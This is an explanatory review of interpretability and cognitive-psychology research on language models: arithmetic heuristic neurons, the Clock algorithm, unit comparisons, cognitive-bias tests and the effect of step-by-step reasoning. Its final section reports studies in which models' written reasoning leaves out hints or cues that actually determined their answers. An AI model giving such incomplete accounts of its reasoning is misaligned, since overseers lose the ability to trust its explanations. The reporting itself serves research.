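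The evidence on existing models is weaker. When GPT-4o judged the mood of short texts, its accuracy on reworded prompts fell from 69% with familiar templates to 36% with unfamiliar ones. But Shaib and colleagues classed a template as unfamiliar if the model had got the original wording wrong. Prompts that were hard for any other reason would therefore also be classed as unfamiliar, and the model would do worse on their reworded versions too. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative because they don't know whether its training included these templates. They also tested no reasoning models.

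### How Llama3-8B answers 226 − 68

A wrong answer can suggest that a model relied on a cue, but it is hard to tell from a right answer alone how the model reached it. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, therefore looked for the parts of a model that produce correct answers to simple sums. They mainly studied Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta.

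The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has one token for each whole number up to 1,000, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. Components called attention heads move information from one token's position to another. Layers of neurons, called MLPs, then process each position separately. At the last position, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely answer.

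The researchers first located the components that matter by swapping activations. They ran the model on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of each component. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's activity with the recorded version. If that component matters, 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They measured

effect = ½ × [(P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158)]

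where P is a probability before the swap and P* the probability after it. If a swap doubles the probability of 38 and halves that of 158, the effect is 1.

A few attention heads are important because they copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model build up the answer. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit. To check that the circuit was nearly complete, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with averages over many sums. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the model's behaviour on sums that the model normally gets right, measured by the relative logit of the right answer, not by accuracy.

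The next step was to look inside the MLPs. Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the input, and a fixed set of numbers that the activation multiplies. The layer's output is the sum of these products, so each neuron can raise the logits of certain tokens in proportion to its activation. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 across 16 layers, were enough to produce the right answers.

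Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation for many pairs of numbers. One neuron was highly active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when one of the numbers fell within a certain range, or when the result left a particular remainder after division by some number. Neurons that responded to only one of the two numbers often passed information to later layers instead of raising the logits of particular answers.

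An invented example shows how such votes can select 158. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number that ends in 8. Only 158 gets three points, although no single neuron picks it out. In the real model, the votes differ in strength, and each changes the logits only slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, a collection of narrow pattern detectors whose combined votes produce the answer without a general algorithm.

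They classified 91% of the top neurons as implementing at least one such heuristic. The standard was fairly loose, because a neuron qualified if the sums that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic should cover. They had also drawn up the list of heuristics by inspecting the neurons.

Removing neurons is a stronger test. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got most of the affected sums right because several other heuristics supported the right answer, and because some neurons did not respond to every sum they should have covered. Switching off neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more.

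On average, the model had more relevant neurons for sums it got wrong than for sums it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of heuristics. For the sums it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Saved versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, from different points in its training showed that the heuristics developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

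### The same sum in words and code

If these neurons detect only patterns in "226 − 68 =", they should help little when the same calculation appears in a word problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama models with symbols, word problems and Python code. The form affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems.

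However, the three forms shared a core of important neurons. When the model solved a problem in one form but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

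Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from different activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The recovery rates are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the neurons tested lie in the layers where the model forms its answer. Copying their activity from a successful run into a failed one may therefore largely copy the answer. The test also doesn't explain why the failed run produced the wrong activity.

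They also checked whether each shared neuron implemented the same heuristics in all three forms. The sets of heuristics overlapped considerably, but on average only 30.6% of neurons had exactly the same set in all three. The neurons work across notations, though many respond somewhat differently to words and code.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

When Llama does arithmetic, thousands of neurons contribute to the answer. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They found that two cues explain most of a model's behaviour on this task: the size of the number, which favours 110 cm, and the size of the unit, which favours 1.2 m.

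The right answer depends on the sum of two differences, one between the numbers and one between the units, both measured in base-10 logarithms. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the number 110 is larger than 1.2 by 1.96, while a centimetre is smaller than a metre by 2. The total is −0.04, so 110 cm is slightly shorter. Models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close.

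Sasaki and colleagues fitted regressions that predicted how strongly a model preferred the first quantity to the second, to find out what the models were using. The table shows how well each regression fitted (R²) when Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths. In "close comparisons", the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Information used by the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
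|---|---|---|
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| How much the numbers and the units differ | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| True difference in length | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The bottom right figure is partly a consequence of the selection, because the true difference hardly varies among close comparisons. The success of the two simple cues in predicting the model's preferences is more informative. Both cues are the same for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, although the right answers are opposite. A model that converted the units exactly would distinguish the two cases, so its preferences would be much harder to predict from the cues alone.

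Sasaki and colleagues also found directions in the model's activity that corresponded to the difference in numbers and the difference in units, and replaced the activity in those directions with activity from other questions. The model's answers changed as predicted more often than when the researchers targeted other quantities, such as the two lengths on a common scale. But to predict the new answer, they added the full sizes of the two differences, which is an exact method of comparing lengths. The interventions therefore support the claim that the model uses these two differences, while the evidence that it uses them crudely, relying more on which number and which unit is larger than on how much larger, comes from the regressions.

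### Evidence for general procedures

Small networks can learn procedures that work for every case. The best-studied example is modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a small transformer had learned to do modular addition using angles.

The network represents a number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w determines how far each step of 1 goes round. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplication:

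cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. This is called the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes another, the Pizza algorithm, which uses the average of the two points instead. It needs only absolute values, which networks with ReLU units can compute more easily than products.

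Networks may apparently memorise their training examples for a long time before they learn such a procedure and quite suddenly begin to answer new examples correctly. This change, known as grokking, typically makes the network's solution simpler, as Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The heuristics in Pythia, by contrast, developed gradually.

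In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that large language models also use the Clock algorithm. They studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also examined. The models represented each number by its position on a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two numbers' helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer.

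A simplified calculation shows how the circles can identify a sum such as 26 + 32 = 58. Suppose each candidate's score on a circle is the cosine of the angle between that candidate and 58.

| Candidate | Repeats every 2 | Every 5 | Every 10 | Every 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 59 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

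The three smaller circles settle the last digit, and the largest one indicates the rough size of the number.

To test whether the model uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's activity for a number with their fitted helix. For addition, the helix restored 86% as much of the right answer's logit as the original activity did. It needed only nine components and did better than a standard statistical summary of the activity. It did worse on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of the additions right, so the models don't carry out the procedure perfectly.

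There is also evidence that models reuse their method of addition across topics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used ordinary additions to identify circles like these in a Llama model. Changing those circles while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours changed its answers accordingly. The model apparently calculated with ordinary base-10 numbers, even though months repeat every 12 and weekdays every 7. This would be unexpected if the model used separate tricks for each topic.

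But finding circles does not by itself prove that a model uses the Clock algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that similar representations of numbers can function in fundamentally different ways in different models. In models trained on addition from scratch, whether circular patterns appeared depended on how the text was divided into tokens. Errors may also indicate how a model computes. According to *Close enough?* (2026), earlier research attributes off-by-one errors in long additions to noise that pushes a carried digit over a boundary. Such an error would be a fault in carrying out a general procedure, not the result of a missing rule for a particular pair of numbers.

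### Can enough heuristics make an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular representations, but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts overlap, because the circles capture much the same patterns as the remainder and range heuristics. A circle that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, one that repeats every 10 identifies the last digit, and one that repeats every 100 favours numbers near the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that their helices could model the activity of individual neurons.

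The heuristics also do more calculation than the term implies. A neuron that detects results between 150 and 180 must respond to 226 − 68 and 190 − 30 but not to 226 − 30. To do this, it must combine the two numbers in a way that approximates subtraction, or receive such a combination from earlier layers. Calling the neuron a pattern detector does not explain how the network computes the pattern.

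Small networks that learn modular addition show that a network can add up votes and still carry out an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how several remainders can together identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each cluster of neurons votes for a set of roughly evenly spaced answers by raising their logits, and the votes from different clusters are added together. Knowing that a network adds up votes is therefore not enough to tell whether it has a general method.

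Beckmann and Queloz suggest asking which mechanisms handle each task, since one model can contain both heuristics and more general circuits. In their account, a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. Compactness is a matter of degree. There are 500,500 additions of whole numbers with a total below 1,000, far too many for each to have its own neuron among Llama's 3,200 top neurons for addition. But those neurons are still a much longer solution than the rule for column addition, which fits in a few sentences.

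Generality is a better test because it affects what the model can do. Someone who knows column addition can add numbers of any length by repeating the same step. A set of votes for the answers from 0 to 999 cannot represent a larger answer unless the model has a further procedure for combining the parts. By this standard, enough heuristics can amount to an algorithm for a limited set of problems if they solve all of them correctly. Llama3-8B does not meet even this limited standard, since it makes mistakes on numbers within its usual range. The unit comparisons are further from meeting it, because no weighting of the two simple cues could distinguish 110 cm from 130 cm.

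The strongest claim in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, that the model has no algorithm, goes beyond the evidence. The experiments show which neurons matter and that their contributions add together, but those neurons could still carry out a general procedure together, perhaps inaccurately. There is good evidence for the opposite claim, that Llama adds by rotating numbers on a clock, for numbers below 100, but much less evidence that it multiplies or divides this way.

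### Votes compared with human heuristics

The unit comparisons come closest to a heuristic from psychology. The model's preference depends mostly on which way each cue points, as it does in tallying. But pure tallying would tie 110 cm with 1.2 m, because each option has one cue in its favour. The regression could give the cues different weights, so its success doesn't show that the model counts them equally. Sasaki and colleagues did not test people, so the resemblance is to a formal model of human choice.

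Llama's arithmetic is much less like take-the-best, which ignores every cue after the decisive one, so deleting a later cue cannot change the choice. Llama adds up the contributions of all the relevant neurons with no stopping rule, and removing almost any group of heuristics made its answers less accurate. The closest match among the procedures psychologists have studied is a weighted sum of all the cues, but Llama uses hundreds or thousands of cues, far more than a person could consciously compare.

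People can also subtract in columns, working out 226 − 68 one digit at a time and borrowing where necessary. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single token, so the digits are not separate parts of its input. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that reads digits separately might use a different method. All these arithmetic experiments also required an immediate answer, so the model could not use written working to deal with one digit at a time.

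## Does step-by-step reasoning free a language model from its shortcuts?

A language model can subtract 68 from 226 one digit at a time, as people do on paper, if it writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before answering, which has improved results in mathematics and coding. Writing out the steps might let a model use a proper method instead of the many small cues behind an immediate answer.

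Researchers often compare step-by-step reasoning in language models to dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic intuition (System 1) and slow, effortful deliberation (System 2). Many intuitive answers are based on heuristics, and deliberation can correct them. In this comparison, a model's immediate answer corresponds to intuition and its written reasoning to deliberation.

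The bat-and-ball problem is a well-known example of an intuitive error. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, because $1.10 divides easily into $1 and 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents.

The problem comes from the cognitive reflection test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. According to *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), people's scores predict their performance on other reasoning tasks better than intelligence measures alone. The test therefore seems to measure people's tendency to check their first answer, a step Kahneman thinks they usually skip.

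### Intuitive errors in the GPT models

Thilo Hagendorff and Sarah Fabi, who had earlier compared shortcuts with one-clever-cue heuristics, worked with the psychologist Michal Kosinski to test OpenAI's models on such problems. They found that intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT (*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, 2023). The preprint, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), gives the figures for 150 newly written problems.

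| Who answered | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error because they did not understand the problems well enough to make it. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" to a question that asked for a number of days. Within this range of models, making the human-like error was therefore a sign of better understanding.

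The comparison between a model's step-by-step reasoning and human deliberation is weak in one respect, because the model produces each word of its reasoning by the same automatic process as an immediate answer. Each new word can draw on the text written so far, which works like a notepad, but a chain of thought is still a series of fast steps, any of which could rely on a shortcut.

### Memory, better intuition or reasoning

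A model may answer the bat-and-ball problem correctly without reasoning through it. The problem and its solution may have been in the training data, or the model's immediate answers may have become good enough to avoid the intuitive wrong answer. Testing each possibility requires a different experiment.

Hagendorff and colleagues rewrote the problems to guard against memorised answers. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more than the camera, so the camera costs 20 cents. A model could not have memorised this answer, but it could have learned from the many published discussions of the original problem to subtract the difference from the total and halve the result.

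They also showed that a model's intuition can improve without written reasoning. They gave GPT-3 solved examples before each problem and let it answer directly. One type of problem asks, for example, how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. GPT-3's accuracy on these problems rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, because the answer is always the time given in the question. On problems like the bat and ball, accuracy rose from 0% to about 78% after 30 examples.

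A rule like "repeat the time" is a shortcut that happens to give the right answer to every problem in the set. Small changes to the problems would expose it. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, 100 machines need ten minutes to make 200 widgets, but the rule still gives five. If the bat costs $1, rather than $1 more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents, but a model that had learned to halve the remainder would answer 5 cents. The rewritten problems kept the original structure, so they could not reveal this kind of error.

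The researchers tested how much written reasoning helped by prompting GPT-3 to use it and preventing two later models from using it. Telling GPT-3 to use algebra greatly reduced its intuitive errors, but most of its new answers were wrong in other ways. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by only seven percentage points when it had to answer without explaining, and ChatGPT-3.5's hardly changed. Most of ChatGPT-4's success on these problems therefore came from better immediate answers, whether through general skill or familiarity with this kind of puzzle.

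Newer reasoning models can still fail when a familiar idea appears in an unfamiliar form, as OpenAI's o3 did with the planetary forces in Vafa and colleagues' test. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tests models on a task that is harder to solve from memory, inventing new reflection problems that each have an obvious wrong answer and a single right one. When a problem doesn't meet the requirements, the model has to explain the failure, write advice for itself and try again. The paper reports systematic failures even with this chance to reflect.

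### Biases on judgement tasks

Reflection problems have a provably correct answer, but many human biases concern estimates and choices that no calculation can settle. In early tests, language models often made different mistakes from people. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, GPT-3.5 gave the most human-like biased answers of any model, but these made up only 21.7% of its responses. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* found signs of the availability heuristic when ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged the frequency of words. On a logic task in which people tend to look for confirming evidence, the models were more accurate than people in all but one condition. The results varied with the language of the prompt.

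In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of bias in three models that had no special training in reasoning. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on which item came first in 30% to 66% of cases. On opinion questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Prompts designed to counter the bias greatly reduced this preference. But similar prompts made the models slightly less accurate on judgement biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself.

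If written reasoning works like human deliberation, more of it should reduce such biases. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this on 30 management scenarios and seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each scenario had a plain version and one with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a scale with n options, and the bias score was

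s = k × (average choice with manipulation − average choice without) / (n − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score is a shift in the human direction. For example, if an irrelevant high number raises the average choice on an 11-point scale from 5.0 to 6.6, the score is 0.16.

| Bias | Usual effect in people | Models' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Estimates move towards an irrelevant number | +0.16 |
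| Framing | Describing outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | Losses count for more than equal gains | −0.59 |
| Confirmation | People favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.14 |
| Escalation of commitment | People persist with a failing plan | −0.07 |
| Availability | Easily remembered examples seem more frequent | −0.04 |

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models answering directly. The overall size of the biases did not reliably shrink in any of the models as the reasoning got longer. Each bias was tested with just five scenarios, so only the scores for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable.

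Some of these scores may not measure bias. Kraishan suggests that a chooser who simply maximises expected value would produce the same loss-aversion result. If so, the two versions of those scenarios differed in a way that a rational chooser should respond to, and we shouldn't expect reasoning to lower the score. Anchoring is clearer evidence of bias because the number is irrelevant, and it persisted at every length of reasoning.

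The models also reasoned only briefly, with GPT-5.1 averaging fewer than 120 tokens per answer and Claude at most 620. The study therefore shows that brief reasoning does not remove anchoring, but it provides little evidence about the much longer reasoning that models can produce on hard problems.

Other results on anchoring conflict. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites SynAnchors, a comparison of 11 models in which larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible. Takenami and colleagues also found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they reasoned step by step or were told to ignore the anchor.

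In Kraishan's study, an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios. The average reduction was only about a tenth and was not quite statistically significant.

### Good decisions, different learning

Many decisions depend on feedback from earlier ones. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five models and 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, with 120 people per task. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models. Most of the models did better than people and came close to the best possible score.

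In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly draw from four decks. Two decks pay more at first but lose money in the long run. All five language models outscored people. A mathematical model fitted to the choices indicated that the language models relied more than people on accumulated past results and more consistently chose the option that looked best.

However, each prompt listed the model's previous choices and their outcomes, whereas people presumably had to remember theirs. Differences in memory could therefore explain part of the difference in learning. Limited memory also seemed to constrain people in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments with coloured figures.

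In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, each red or blue. Players see how many boxes are each colour, choose a colour and bet between 5% and 95% of their score. People made small bets when the colours split six to four and much larger ones when the odds were better. Most models changed their bets only a little, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% throughout.

Li and colleagues treat a 95% bet on the more common colour as optimal because it maximises the expected score. But one win and one loss at that stake leave a player with less than a tenth of the original score. A player's score grows fastest in the long run with bets of 20% when the colours are split six to four and 80% when they are split nine to one. By that standard, people were sensible to adjust their bets as they did, and the models' approach was reckless.

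The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Scimeca and colleagues adapted to study cue preferences in networks. Players must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the five models did better than people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as people. These models could therefore give up a cue that had stopped working when they received feedback.

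People made more random errors than errors from sticking to an old rule, while the four better models did the opposite. This difference is partly a result of good play. The rule changes without warning, so even a perfect player usually makes a mistake when it changes, and that mistake counts as sticking to the old rule. As a player makes fewer random errors, these unavoidable mistakes become a larger share of the total.

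### Can more reasoning make answers worse?

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that longer reasoning makes answers worse when a model cannot tell how reliable its evidence is, and connects this to take-the-best. The theory comes from active inference, in which an agent tries to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Each cue lowers expected free energy by giving information about the answer. In Bogdan's version, each cue also raises it, because the agent commits itself to a belief about how reliable its own assumptions are. The agent should stop once a cue would raise expected free energy by more than it lowers it.

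Bogdan proves that this policy makes the same choices as take-the-best when each cue outweighs all the later ones together, which is essentially Martignon and Hoffrage's condition for weighted sums. Under that condition, adding up all the cues also gives the same choice, so the equivalence cannot explain why using more cues would make a choice less accurate. Stopping has an advantage because the theory assigns a penalty to further commitment.

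Bogdan tried 1,875 combinations of settings in a simplified version of the theory with yes/no cues. Stopping after one cue was best in only 40 of them. In the rest, it was best to use no cues or all of them. Bogdan's main result relies on a different version, with continuous quantities.

The experiment used 45 questions. Fourteen were questions with definite answers, such as simple multiplications and probabilities. The other 31 were meant to be unanswerable, and a response to one of these counted as correct only if the model chose "cannot be determined". Most of the 31 were long-range forecasts, such as whether trade within Africa will exceed 30% of the continent's total trade by 2030. Seven models answered every question five times under each of five instructions, giving 7,875 responses.

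| Instruction | Chose "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Use three steps or fewer | 66.5% |
| Use about seven steps | 64.7% |
| Use about fifteen steps | 64.4% |
| Reason without a limit | 62.1% |

Reasoning lowered the average by 12.7 percentage points on these questions and by only 1.7 points on those with definite answers. The estimated drop was 17.3 points in a regression that allowed for differences between models and questions, with a 95% interval from 7.7 to 25.5. Most of the drop occurred between no reasoning and three steps, and going from three steps to fifteen changed the result by only about two points.

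The effect also varied between models. It was clear in three Qwen models, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed weaker signs of it that were inconclusive for either model alone. In the two weakest models, it was absent (Mistral-7B) or reversed (Phi-3.5). Bogdan considers this variation consistent with the theory. But the analysis compares the change on open questions with the change on definite ones, and Phi-3.5's accuracy on definite questions fell by more than 20 points when it reasoned step by step, so at least part of its reversal may come from mistakes in arithmetic and probability.

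A more serious problem is that the scoring marks a model wrong if it weighs the evidence and forecasts "no" on African trade, although that forecast may be reasonable and may turn out to be right. The drop therefore measures how often reasoning led a model to commit to an answer. The scoring favors models that decline to choose, whereas the take-the-best heuristic always chooses.

Some of the questions may also have answers. One from the pilot study defines a made-up type of sequence by an inequality and asks whether 1, 3/2, 5/3, 7/4 and so on belongs to it. The sequence satisfies the inequality at every step, so "yes" is at least a defensible answer, although the definition leaves one term unexplained. When longer reasoning led Mistral-7B to answer "cannot be determined", Bogdan counted it as recognizing uncertainty.

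Bogdan registered the hypothesis and the standard for confirming it before collecting the main data, and released the code and responses. The result met that standard. However, when one planned check let the effect of reasoning vary by question, the probability of a negative effect fell to 0.935, just below the required 0.95. Three other planned checks needed confidence ratings that Bogdan had not collected.

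Bogdan's paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, Evolutionairy AI in Toronto, and it included no models trained to reason. Kraishan's results offer only limited support, because the tasks were different and bias neither fell nor rose reliably with more reasoning. For now, Bogdan's evidence supports the narrower claim that prompting some models to reason makes them less likely to answer that a question is open.

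### Deciding how long to reason

A person with several strategies has to choose between them. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that people learn which one to use from feedback, so someone who has done well by relying on one good cue becomes more likely to do so again. The flexible formula from Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues' experiments is an alternative account, in which people keep a single strategy and adjust the weights of its cues.

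Reasoning models also acquire their habits from feedback. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that is rewarded. But this training happens before anyone uses the model, and an ordinary model's parameters stay fixed during use. The model can then adapt only to what is in its prompt, as the models did in the card-sorting task, whereas a person who notices halfway through a task that a quick rule is failing can switch to another for good.

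Users can set a limit on reasoning, but this only partly controls its length. When Kraishan raised the limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, Claude's average reasoning length rose only from 437 to 620 tokens. GPT-5.1's stayed almost the same because the service converted all the limits to an effort setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of its responses.

*CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a small language model that repeats an internal calculation until a separate, learned rule stops it. The model averaged 2.8 steps to continue a sentence about the capital of France and 8.4 steps on the bat-and-ball problem. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of human-like reasoning. The bat-and-ball prompt is also much longer and contains more numbers, so the extra steps do not show that the model detected a trap.

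A learned sense of difficulty can also fail when problems are hard. Shojaee and colleagues, whose work Kraishan cites, found that some models' reasoning effort collapsed on such problems. Take-the-best can stop without estimating difficulty, but its stopping rule doesn't detect when a problem requires more than one cue.

### Reasons that omit the deciding cue

A model's written reasoning may not include what determined its answer. Kraishan cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which models' explanations justified their answers but left out cues the answers depended on. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models, whose written reasoning usually omitted the hints that had influenced them.

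People can also misreport how they reached a judgement. In Kahneman's attribute substitution, for example, people are unaware that they have answered an easier question than the one asked, so they could hardly mention it in an explanation. Omitting a cue therefore doesn't by itself distinguish models from people. But because a model can omit a cue it used, a sensible explanation is weak evidence that it has stopped using a shortcut. A better test is to change only the suspected cue and see whether the answer changes.

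The risk depends on the kind of problem. In the bat-and-ball problem, anyone can check each line of the algebra, and a valid derivation justifies the answer even if the model had already reached 5 cents. An estimate raised by an irrelevant number can't be checked this way. The explanation may list only good reasons for a high figure, and a reader who sees only the explanation cannot tell how much the irrelevant number contributed.
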